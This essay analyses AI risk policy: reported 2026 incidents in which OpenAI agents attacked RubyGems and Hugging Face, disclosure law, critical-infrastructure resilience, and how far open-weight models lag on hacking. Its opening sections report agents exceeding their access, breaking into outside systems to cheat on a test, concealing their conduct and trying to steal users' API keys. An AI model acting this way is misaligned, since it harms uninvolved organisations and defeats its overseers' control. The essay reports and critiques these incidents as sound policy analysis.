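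Four months later, outsiders explained the incident in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026), using only the packages that anyone could download. Many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details. OpenAI had already confirmed that its agents were behind an attack on a little-known German wiki, and the RubyGems agents had retrieved files in much the same way. OpenAI then confirmed the RubyGems incident too, but said its agents had used the platform for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*).

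That description leaves out a serious finding. Kitts and colleagues report that the agents also tried to steal users' API keys, which let a program act on a user's behalf, by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. It is unclear whether they succeeded. RubyGems did not fix the flaw until more than two months later, after someone discovered it independently. A timely warning from OpenAI could have protected users throughout that time.

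People in the RubyGems community said that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) suggests that either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs after the later incidents, or it knew and chose to stay silent. A reporting law would help mainly if OpenAI knew, because companies cannot report attacks they have not noticed. The law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents to cover unnoticed attacks.

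The two attacks by OpenAI's agents came to light in different ways:

| Incident | Who noticed first | How the source became known | Time this took |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | RubyGems | Outside researchers traced the packages to OpenAI | Four months |
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | OpenAI investigated and accepted responsibility | 13 days from the start of the main attack |

### Incidents at other companies

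By September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems, according to Muncaster. Axios reports that Meta's models had also hacked real systems during testing.

In April Anthropic had said that a copy of Mythos used internally had gained access it was not supposed to have. The company found out when the model emailed one of its researchers, who was having lunch in a park, Booth reports. A company that learns of a breach from the agent itself needs better monitoring, because another agent may not report what it has done.

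### What the law required

OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack on Hugging Face, according to Booth. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents, but only those that could kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank on AI law, thinks companies will therefore report "only the most grievous incidents". The known harm from the RubyGems attack was also far below this threshold.

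Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, says the version the legislature passed would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He blames lobbying by OpenAI and others for the narrower version that the governor signed. Booth also found no law on how securely companies must run AI systems internally, as these agents were being run.

A high threshold spares regulators from reading thousands of trivial reports, but it also excludes the near misses from which they could learn most. American pilots can report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA and get some protection from penalties. To capture near misses in AI, a rule could require companies to report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, however little damage it does. That would have covered the Hugging Face incident and probably the RubyGems one. It might miss an agent that did harm through a public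 form, for instance by sending the police a false tip. Companies should also have to tell the owner of the affected system, who may have a flaw to fix.

The incidents also show what the other evidence-seeking policies could add. The OpenAI employee who told Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company would speak only anonymously. Whistleblower protection might have brought that information to a regulator earlier. The RubyGems researchers could work from public files, but outsiders testing a company's agents directly may have to break its terms of use. A safe harbour would make such testing much less risky for them.

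### Downstream defences against misaligned AI

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the defences society needs against misuse, such as better cybersecurity, will protect against misaligned AI as well.

The agent in the Hugging Face incident was misaligned in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because it acted against its developer's intent. Nobody at OpenAI wanted it to attack another company. OpenAI itself concluded that the failure was one of alignment as much as security, CyberScoop reports. Some experts still dislike describing the incident as AI out of control. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had not gone rogue, because "it was asked to do something, and it did it", by cheating.

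Downstream defences worked to a considerable extent. Hugging Face shut out the intruder without needing to know whether it was a criminal or a misaligned agent. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws mostly traditional lessons from the case, such as giving each program as little access as possible and making its credentials expire quickly. It describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as the new elements.

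The investigation also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's call to give defenders wide access to AI. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advised other organisations to have a suitable model ready before they need one.

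But Hugging Face is an AI company with staff who could build and run such tools. Even so, the agents moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend before it stopped them. A hospital could fare much worse, because its defences are weaker and an interruption can harm patients. The agents also had a narrow goal that did not require them to damage anything. Defences that contained them might not contain a system trying to cause as much harm as possible.

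The incidents weaken another part of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, and they expect early trials to expose a misaligned system before anyone gives it important work. A test in July did expose OpenAI's agents, but the agents carried out their attack during that test and harmed a company that had nothing to do with it. An AI company's experiments can therefore harm organizations that refuse to adopt AI, such as a hospital.

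This makes protections at the source more important. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has audited safety-critical systems, told Booth that OpenAI's test environment was not fully sealed off, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software packages. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect systems from the internet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network supports stronger containment but also wants society to prepare for a time when even the best containment fails. That is also an argument for downstream defences, but as a backup to containment.

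### Misalignment as a speculative risk

In the same essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They use "speculative" in a technical sense that depends on two kinds of uncertainty.

When someone tosses a coin and covers it, their uncertainty about the result is epistemic, because the result already exists and they can learn it by looking. Before the toss there is no result to look at, and the uncertainty is stochastic, meaning that it comes from chance.

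Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the first kind is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers put the probability that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. Their example of the second kind is an analyst's estimate of a 10% risk of nuclear war in the next decade. Measurements are unlikely to resolve that, because the answer depends on events that have not happened.

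A risk is speculative if it may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in this category because the frightening scenarios rest on assumptions that researchers can test. In one famous scenario, an AI system told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. This scenario assumes, among other things, that people would give great power to a system that lacks common sense.

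The Hugging Face attack is relevant to some of these assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor recognised that misalignment was more likely if developers used reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, to pursue a single objective over a long period. But they predicted that agents trained this way would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended, real-world settings. OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst on tasks that might be impossible, when they had a lot of time and computing power. The agents were effective enough to break into a technology company, so this prediction now looks wrong, at least for hacking.

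Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions was more accurate. They imagined a robot that tried to steal paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly, and said that its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. OpenAI did shut down the research prototype that led the attack, and paused some other work on its models, but it didn't notice the problem until a week after the attack peaked.

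Critics think the evidence is already much stronger than "speculative" suggests. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) says the incident matched safety researchers' predictions on more levels than he had thought possible. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asked what to expect from much more powerful systems if OpenAI could not contain the ones in this incident.

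Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the agents were trying to pass a test, and that the victim stopped them within days. The incident still makes it harder to believe that the true risk is zero, because agents have now escaped containment, concealed their conduct and attacked outsiders without being asked to. It does not show that a misaligned system could defeat every defence and cause a catastrophe.

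The comparison with an asteroid is also imperfect, because YR4's path did not depend on anything people were deciding at the time, whereas the risk from AI depends on how companies will train and contain models that do not exist yet. Research can show what today's agents tend to do, but not what companies will decide. In this respect catastrophic misalignment is partly like nuclear war, and governments cannot wait for research to remove all the uncertainty.

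### When demands for evidence delay rules

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that governments can demand too much evidence before they regulate. They criticise, among other views, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that estimates of the risk from advanced AI are not meaningful without past data, and that policymakers should not act on such estimates.

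They argue that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, but Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of that record.

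Industries can exploit the resulting uncertainty. Casper and colleagues quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They see the same tactic in later debates over acid rain and climate change.

Casper and colleagues propose using regulation to produce evidence about AI's risks. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. A government doesn't need proof that a food is harmful to require a label listing what is in it. Similarly, they argue, ignorance about AI's risks is a reason to pass some kinds of regulation, not to delay them.

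Narayanan and Kapoor mostly agree with Casper and colleagues about process rules, since they also support transparency requirements and compulsory incident reports. They disagree about substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing certain models. Casper and colleagues worry that such rules will come too late if supporters have to prove a harm that has never occurred, while Narayanan and Kapoor worry that governments will restrict people's freedom on weak grounds. Some companies have asked for more evidence in bad faith, but a request for evidence can still be reasonable, especially when a rule would be costly or hard to reverse.

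The New York law is a good example of what Casper and colleagues fear. If Bores is right, lobbyists weakened a process rule that would have made incidents public without banning any model. Legislators who later decide whether AI agents are dangerous enough to restrict will then have less evidence than they could have had. Requiring reports only when dozens of lives are at risk is a particularly poor way to learn about a danger before it becomes a catastrophe.

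### Tests of open-ended AI research

Narayanan and Kapoor are also trying to produce evidence that could prove them wrong. Their view would be hard to defend if AI could soon take over AI research and rapidly improve itself. With others, they run CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which gives agents long, messy real-world tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) sets out its rules, which include recording every human intervention, publishing logs and reporting costs along with results. The first task was to develop and publish a mobile app with almost no human help. If agents can do this, app stores may soon need new policies against spam, so the test can also give defenders early warning.

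In August 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reported a later test that dealt directly with AI research. It used the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public, so the answers were not available online. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI models and additional computing power to find an answer and write a paper. The original researchers, who knew their questions thoroughly, then graded the results.

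The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested reasonable ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their credit for AI models unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of these problems during the work, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

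This is useful evidence because most earlier tests used tasks that a computer could score automatically, and agents do much better on those. But Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers is also a very small sample. Agents with an independent 50% chance of success on each paper would fail both a quarter of the time, but they would fail ten in a row only about once in a thousand times. The low scores are more informative than a pass or fail result, but they apply to models that newer ones have since overtaken.

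Kirgis and colleagues plan to use more papers and newer models, and Kapoor and colleagues want to repeat such tests regularly as an early warning of self-improving AI. Helen Toner, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the value of delaying dangerous capabilities, helped write the August paper, as did researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. The paper is therefore fairly close to the joint studies between rival camps that Narayanan and Kapoor recommended. It would be closer if both camps agreed beforehand how many accepted papers, out of how many attempts, should change their minds.

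## AI in critical infrastructure and public institutions

An organisation that depends on an AI system can be harmed if that system fails, even without an attack. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, that American critical infrastructure is becoming dependent on AI in this way. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would badly damage a country's security, economy or public health.

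### Adoption ahead of safeguards

Pendleton and colleagues write about energy, transport, communications, water and banking. They think AI is becoming essential to running the power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, while few safeguards have emerged. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The possible harm varies by sector, from a needless fraud alert when a bank's model fails to a loss of running water when a water company's control system fails.

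AI also depends on the infrastructure it helps run, because its data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. A power cut could therefore disable a model that a grid operator needs to restore power. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in when something goes wrong.

This is hard to reconcile with "AI as Normal Technology", in which Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes have very serious consequences, partly because regulators insist on safety. Both accounts could be right, because "using AI" can mean many things. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* lists uses in infrastructure that range from dashboards to real-time management of electricity demand and, recently, groups of AI agents that support decisions. A utility can use AI to summarise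 maintenance reports without letting it control the valves. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) agrees with the Carnegie paper that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring it, but he runs a company that sells such monitoring. A count of the systems in which AI can act without a person's approval would be better evidence than either side has offered.

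Pendleton and colleagues want operators and governments to apply established methods for bringing digital technology safely into critical systems, and to start now, before changes become too expensive. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky had already called for mapping, strengthening and stress-testing the infrastructure behind AI, so that the failure of one component does not bring down the rest.

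### A hospital tool and a contract reviewer

Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, made a sepsis tool that is a well-documented example of a system failing after hospitals adopted it. Early treatment of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, saves lives. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the tool against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, although it had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests. It had also raised alerts for 18% of all patients, with about seven false alarms for every correct one.

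Narayanan and Kapoor explain one reason Epic's sepsis prediction tool performed poorly. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. In old records, the tool therefore looked good at predicting cases that a doctor had already noticed, but it was of little use to a doctor who had not yet noticed. Epic later removed this input and advised hospitals to train the tool on their own patients.

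A public institution had a similar failure in 2025. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, wrote an AI program to find Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) contracts to cancel. In June, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that the program had flagged more than 2,000 contracts after reading only about the first 10,000 characters of each. The program valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. By then, the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research.

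The VA said its staff reviewed the contracts before cancelling any, so the program may not have caused every cancellation. Lavingia said he would never advise anyone to run his code and simply follow its output. Epic tested its tool in a misleading way, while the VA program seems to have had very little testing before officials relied on it.

### Ways to limit the damage

A hospital could have caught Epic's error through **staged deployment**. It would first run the tool without alerting doctors and compare its predictions with what happened to patients. It would then try the tool on one ward before using it everywhere. Developers of self-driving cars have worked this way for two decades, expanding to harder conditions only as the cars improved. Delay also does harm, because patients go without a good sepsis tool while it is being tested. In his slides, Narayanan calls the two dangers "hasty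 adoption" and "runaway bureaucracy".

Trials will not reveal every fault, so an institution also needs a way to work without the AI system. In December 2015, hackers took over the controls of Ukraine's power grid and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours. The same manual fallback would have worked if a faulty AI had cut the power, provided the company still employed people who knew how to restore it by hand.

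Those skills can fade quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. When the doctors worked without AI, they found such growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed. But it suggests institutions should make staff practise without AI, as airlines make pilots practise for engine failure.

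Fallbacks matter in welfare offices as well as power stations. Weyl, Evans and White (2026), in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, praise India's digital identity system, Aadhaar, for helping bring banking to hundreds of millions of people. But when the system failed to recognise people, some of the poorest lost food rations and pensions. A shopkeeper authorised to accept another form of identification could have given them their rations.

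**Diversity of suppliers** protects against the loss of any one of them. When Anthropic switched off two models worldwide in June 2026, a customer with a second supplier could carry on. Diversity helps less against mistakes, because models from different companies often make the same ones. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of language models on a set of test questions and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A hospital that compared two models' answers would not notice those errors. The suppliers may also rent servers from the same cloud company, a concentration that Pendleton and colleagues warned about in 2024.

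Some failures happen too fast for anyone to switch to another system. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading is thought to have played a part. An **automatic halt** helped to end the fall when one futures exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Regulators then introduced similar halts, known as circuit breakers, for individual shares. But on 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

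A water company can't shut down for five minutes the way a stock exchange can halt trading, but it can have a simple program take over if the AI tries to move pressure outside a safe range. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue for limits of this kind because AI copes poorly when one failure sets off another in ways its training didn't cover, which is also when operators most need help.

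Sharma and Pursiainen describe four modes of human oversight and match them to sectors by task complexity, risk and severity of consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor would warn against relying too much on the sector, because risk can vary more between tasks within a sector than between sectors. For example, a hospital can let AI read a scanned form without much supervision, but a doctor should approve a change of dose.

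Human approval is most valuable where a mistake would seriously hurt someone. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system to accuse people of fraud without human review. The agency later rechecked about 22,000 of these accusations and found that 93% were wrong. But a reviewer needs time, information and the authority to overrule the system. An official who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably approve whatever the system recommends.

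### STOC changes its rules

Reviewers at scientific conferences are also short of time. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee that selects the papers says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list had 1,665 in November 2026.

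The committee's 99 members argued intensely and then voted for four main changes.

| New rule | Committee's reasons | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No more than five papers per author | Leaves time to discuss each paper properly | A large group can still submit many papers under different names |
| Authors give their names | They must stand behind their work, and it is easier to avoid conflicts of interest | Reviewers may favour famous people |
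| All submissions are public | Discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use AI without breaking confidentiality | Rejected authors lose their privacy |
| An author explains the paper in a 20–30 minute video | Shows whether the author understands it | Good researchers can be poor speakers |

Authors may use AI, but STOC's call for papers requires them to disclose any substantial use. Reviewers may use it too, if the authors consent. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* do not require reviewers to watch the videos, which would take at least 555 hours for 1,665 papers. But a reviewer may reject a technically strong paper for a poor talk alone. This makes sense for a meeting where people come to learn from each other, but it could exclude a correct and important proof.

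In a 2017 experiment at another computer science conference, Andrew Tomkins and colleagues found that reviewers who could see authors' names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from top universities.

STOC will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, so nobody knows yet whether the rules have helped. Submissions more than doubled despite the limit, though they might have risen further without it. Two related conferences grew by 50% and 66%, and a large machine-learning conference went from 20,000 papers to 60,000. The public list does not show how many of the papers are good. The committee calls the rules experiments, but it changed several things at once, so it will have trouble telling which worked. FOCS, another leading theory conference, is still asking researchers about possible changes in a survey open until January 2027 (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026,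 *FOCS community survey*).

STOC is a mildly encouraging example for Kapoor and colleagues, who want institutions to reform, because it changed its procedures within one annual cycle while keeping its purpose. But it could do so because one committee had the authority to decide and a single steering body could approve the result, whereas nobody has comparable authority over American infrastructure.

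### Who would pay and who would have to act

According to OpenMined, private companies make up 80% of the owners and operators of US critical infrastructure. Pendleton and colleagues address their recommendations to every branch of federal and state government, to businesses and to non-governmental organisations. They think the AI boom can support the added burden of stronger resilience measures. That is plausible for a technology company building a data centre, but much less so for a small water company buying its first AI product. If the water company has to keep a manual fallback, the cost falls on its customers through their bills, on taxpayers through a grant, or on the AI supplier if it includes the protection in its product.

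Suppliers have an obvious reason to prefer the first two. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) mentions the objection that talk of resilience can pass responsibility to the people downstream, who then have to adjust to whatever companies release. The best answer is to make suppliers responsible for faults they can fix, such as a misleading accuracy test, and operators responsible for what only they control, such as staff training.

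Legal duties are patchy. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, argues for treating AI infrastructure as a separate critical sector. Designation would bring more coordination between companies and government, but would not by itself oblige a power company to keep a fallback. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* describes a 2023 executive order that required the agencies responsible for each sector to assess the risks of using AI there. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI used as a safety component in services such as electricity and water.

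### Why governments spend too little

The benefits of resilience are widely spread, so a company may not find it worth paying for. Suppose a backup system would cost a power company $2 million and prevent expected losses of $1 million to the company and $5 million to its customers. Society would gain $4 million, but the company would lose $1 million, so it won't buy the system unless someone subsidizes the purchase or requires it. Weyl and colleagues see the same imbalance across the economy, where the institutions that have to absorb AI capabilities receive only a tiny fraction of what companies and investors spend on the capabilities themselves.

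Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the US government is in good shape to solve such problems, although governments exist partly to do so. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they admit that resilience needs action from many more people than nonproliferation does. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to work together, and someone has to get information quickly to thousands of organisations. They say this is difficult because veto points and procedures have accumulated over decades, and they call the government's record on resilience underwhelming. They had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers.

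A legal challenge served as a veto point against a federal cybersecurity requirement for water systems. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry associations sued, a court suspended the requirement, and the agency withdrew it in October.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer repairing ordinary policymaking to relying on restriction, because the country will need working policymaking for later technologies too. They say restriction is tempting because a president can impose it alone and because it places the burden on the companies that create the risk, which people find morally satisfying. But they warn that governments that don't invest in resilience will be forced into restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective.

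This is a serious concession, but whether it defeats the agenda depends on how far the measures need every organisation to do its part. Suppose ten organisations each have an independent 80% chance of acting. All ten will act only about 11% of the time, so a plan that needs all of them will usually fail. An early warning system is close to this, since it fails if Congress does not fund it, if no agency runs it or if utilities ignore the warnings. But if the ten are water companies installing their own manual controls, on average eight will act and provide about 80% of the benefit, without having to coordinate.

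Resilience therefore holds up better under weak government than Kapoor and Narayanan's concession suggests, but unevenly. The customers of the two companies that did nothing are still unprotected, and they will often be in poorer places. The agenda also works best where a strong regulator already exists. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved its first circuit breakers for individual shares about five weeks after the Flash Crash, because it had clear authority over a small number of exchanges. Water is harder to regulate this way because the United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems.

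Restriction, like resilience, needs competent government. An official can quickly order a company to withdraw a model, but for the restriction to last, the official must judge the danger correctly and persuade other countries to cooperate. Conceding that resilience needs competent government does more to weaken the narrower claim that resilience can replace restriction when a serious danger is only months away. A government that could not keep one cybersecurity rule for water systems in force would probably not be ready in time.

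### Measuring resilience

Better measurement could show where to spend limited money. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework of Gandhi and colleagues uses indicators of a country's vulnerability, ability to cope and ability to adapt. For cyberattacks, these might include its reliance on digital services (vulnerability), how quickly organisations install patches (coping) and the supply of newly trained security staff (adapting). Some indicators are rough. For example, they suggest using the number of users of GitHub, a code-sharing website, as a stand-in for the number of cybersecurity professionals.

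A trial of the framework on Australia exposed several practical problems besides the lack of an agreed standard for how much resilience is enough. The researchers found useful, detailed data on health emergencies but no equivalent index for cybersecurity, and much of the information was out of date. Many sources were rankings, which show whether Australia does better than other countries but not whether it would survive a shock. The framework also describes a single moment, and nobody knows how much weight each indicator deserves. A national average could look healthy even if hundreds of small utilities had no fallback.

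Simons and colleagues adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents, and tried it on Microsoft's public documents. They count widespread use of a company's product as adding to society's vulnerability, especially when the product becomes part of critical infrastructure. The company can add to society's ability to cope by giving customers tools that show when an agent is failing, and to its ability to adapt by limiting the product's use in critical settings or publishing what went wrong. The adapted framework makes it possible to compare companies' promises, but documents can't show whether a customer noticed a failure in time. A company may also score higher than one with better engineering because its documents are better written.

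A more direct and convincing test would be for an operator to switch off its AI for a day and record how many customers still had the service. British financial regulators already require something similar. Banks must decide how long each important service could stop before it caused intolerable harm, and show that they can stay within that limit. These limits define how much resilience is enough, at least for one service at a time. A hospital could set a limit of minutes for its medication records and several days for its billing system.

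### Workers and safety nets

Narayanan and Kapoor include fair labour markets among the foundations of resilience. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they should have made it clearer that resilience applies to diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. Large job losses in particular occupations are one diffuse harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in 2025 that copywriters and translators had already lost a substantial number of jobs. Weyl and colleagues fear "productivity without prosperity", in which companies reorganise work faster than people can retrain, bargain or move.

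Unemployment insurance is a good example of a no-regret measure because it protects people whatever caused the job loss. But it still has to work when claims surge. In spring 2020, more than six million Americans claimed benefits in a single week, and many states' old computer systems could not handle the claims.

Wage insurance is a less familiar option. It pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a new one at lower pay. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied an American scheme for older workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade, and found that it got people back to work sooner and increased their total earnings in the long run. The scheme was part of a wider programme that Congress allowed to lapse in 2022. One difficulty with that programme was proving why each job had disappeared. A version for AI would have to avoid this requirement, because it is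 even harder to show that AI led an office to hire three fewer people than to show that imports closed a factory.

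## How long defenders have before capabilities spread

An organisation can install a software patch in a few weeks, but a country needs years to build a network that detects new diseases. Whether such defences are ready in time depends on how long a dangerous capability stays with a few companies before almost anyone can use it. For hacking, that delay was about four to seven months in 2026.

### The adaptation buffer

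Helen Toner, who coined the term "adaptation buffer", defines it as the time between a clear forecast that AI will soon have a dangerous capability and the point when that capability is widely available. The forecast can come before any model has the capability. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

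Buffers end because any fixed level of performance gets cheaper to reach. The best model costs more to train every year, but matching last year's best costs far less than building it did, because training methods and chips improve. Later developers also know that the goal is reachable, and they can train their models on the first model's outputs. Toner notes that a task may need a world-class computing cluster at first and run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. By August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were matching the frontier within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

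A government that only wants to follow the most advanced AI can watch a few huge computing clusters. But if it wants to keep a particular skill from novices, such as hacking a power grid, it has to control every model with that skill, and the number of such models grows each year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could guard the big enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

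A defence is ready in time if:

*time to build it + time to install it < warning before the first capable model + lag until the capability is widely available*

Toner wants defenders to have more time before dangerous capabilities spread. Better forecasts, such as trials of how much models help novices make bioweapons, would let defenders start preparing earlier, and limited delays in releasing dangerous capabilities would give them longer to finish. Governments can also reduce the time defenders need by doing the slow parts in advance, for instance by approving money for a defence before anyone knows exactly which attack it will face.

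A warning helps only if someone acts on it. The new US policy on screening DNA orders takes full effect in October 2027, about two and a half years after Toner thought the buffer for AI help with known pathogens had begun.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the older closed model that a new open-weight model matches and comparing the two release dates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

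AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. AISI also tested the models in simulated computer networks. In one, modeled on a company's network, a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that network as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

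AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it had few of them. They also had no defenders trying to remove the intruder, so the results are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how they would do against a well-run bank.

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into an index of general capability and has a separate index for hacking. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with its October 2025 estimate of three months. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for hacking, using Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

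| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The figures differ partly because the tests cover different things. A developer can be close behind in mathematics but far behind in hacking, and an average over many subjects hides this. AISI's two tests produced different results for the same model, since a model can have the skills for each step of an attack and still fail to complete one that takes 32 steps.

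In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. No open-weight model had matched them by July, so AISI could measure only how long open-weight models had taken to match earlier models. It warned that this lag did not predict how soon others would catch up with the new ones. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

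Catching up took about as long as before. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it too could build complete exploits without human help. Epoch AI's index suggests, however, that GLM-5.3 was still somewhat behind Mythos Preview. AISI then tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on three new simulated networks with stronger security and found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Moonshot had released the model in October and its weights in November, four to five months after Mythos 5 appeared. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

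Capabilities also get cheaper as they become widely available. On the hacking tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could try about 45 times as many targets with DeepSeek.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these measurements start from the public release of a closed model. Companies use their models internally first, so the true frontier is further ahead than the public one. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on Anthropic's internal data. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and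 October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could have missed the acceleration, apart from a jump at Mythos.

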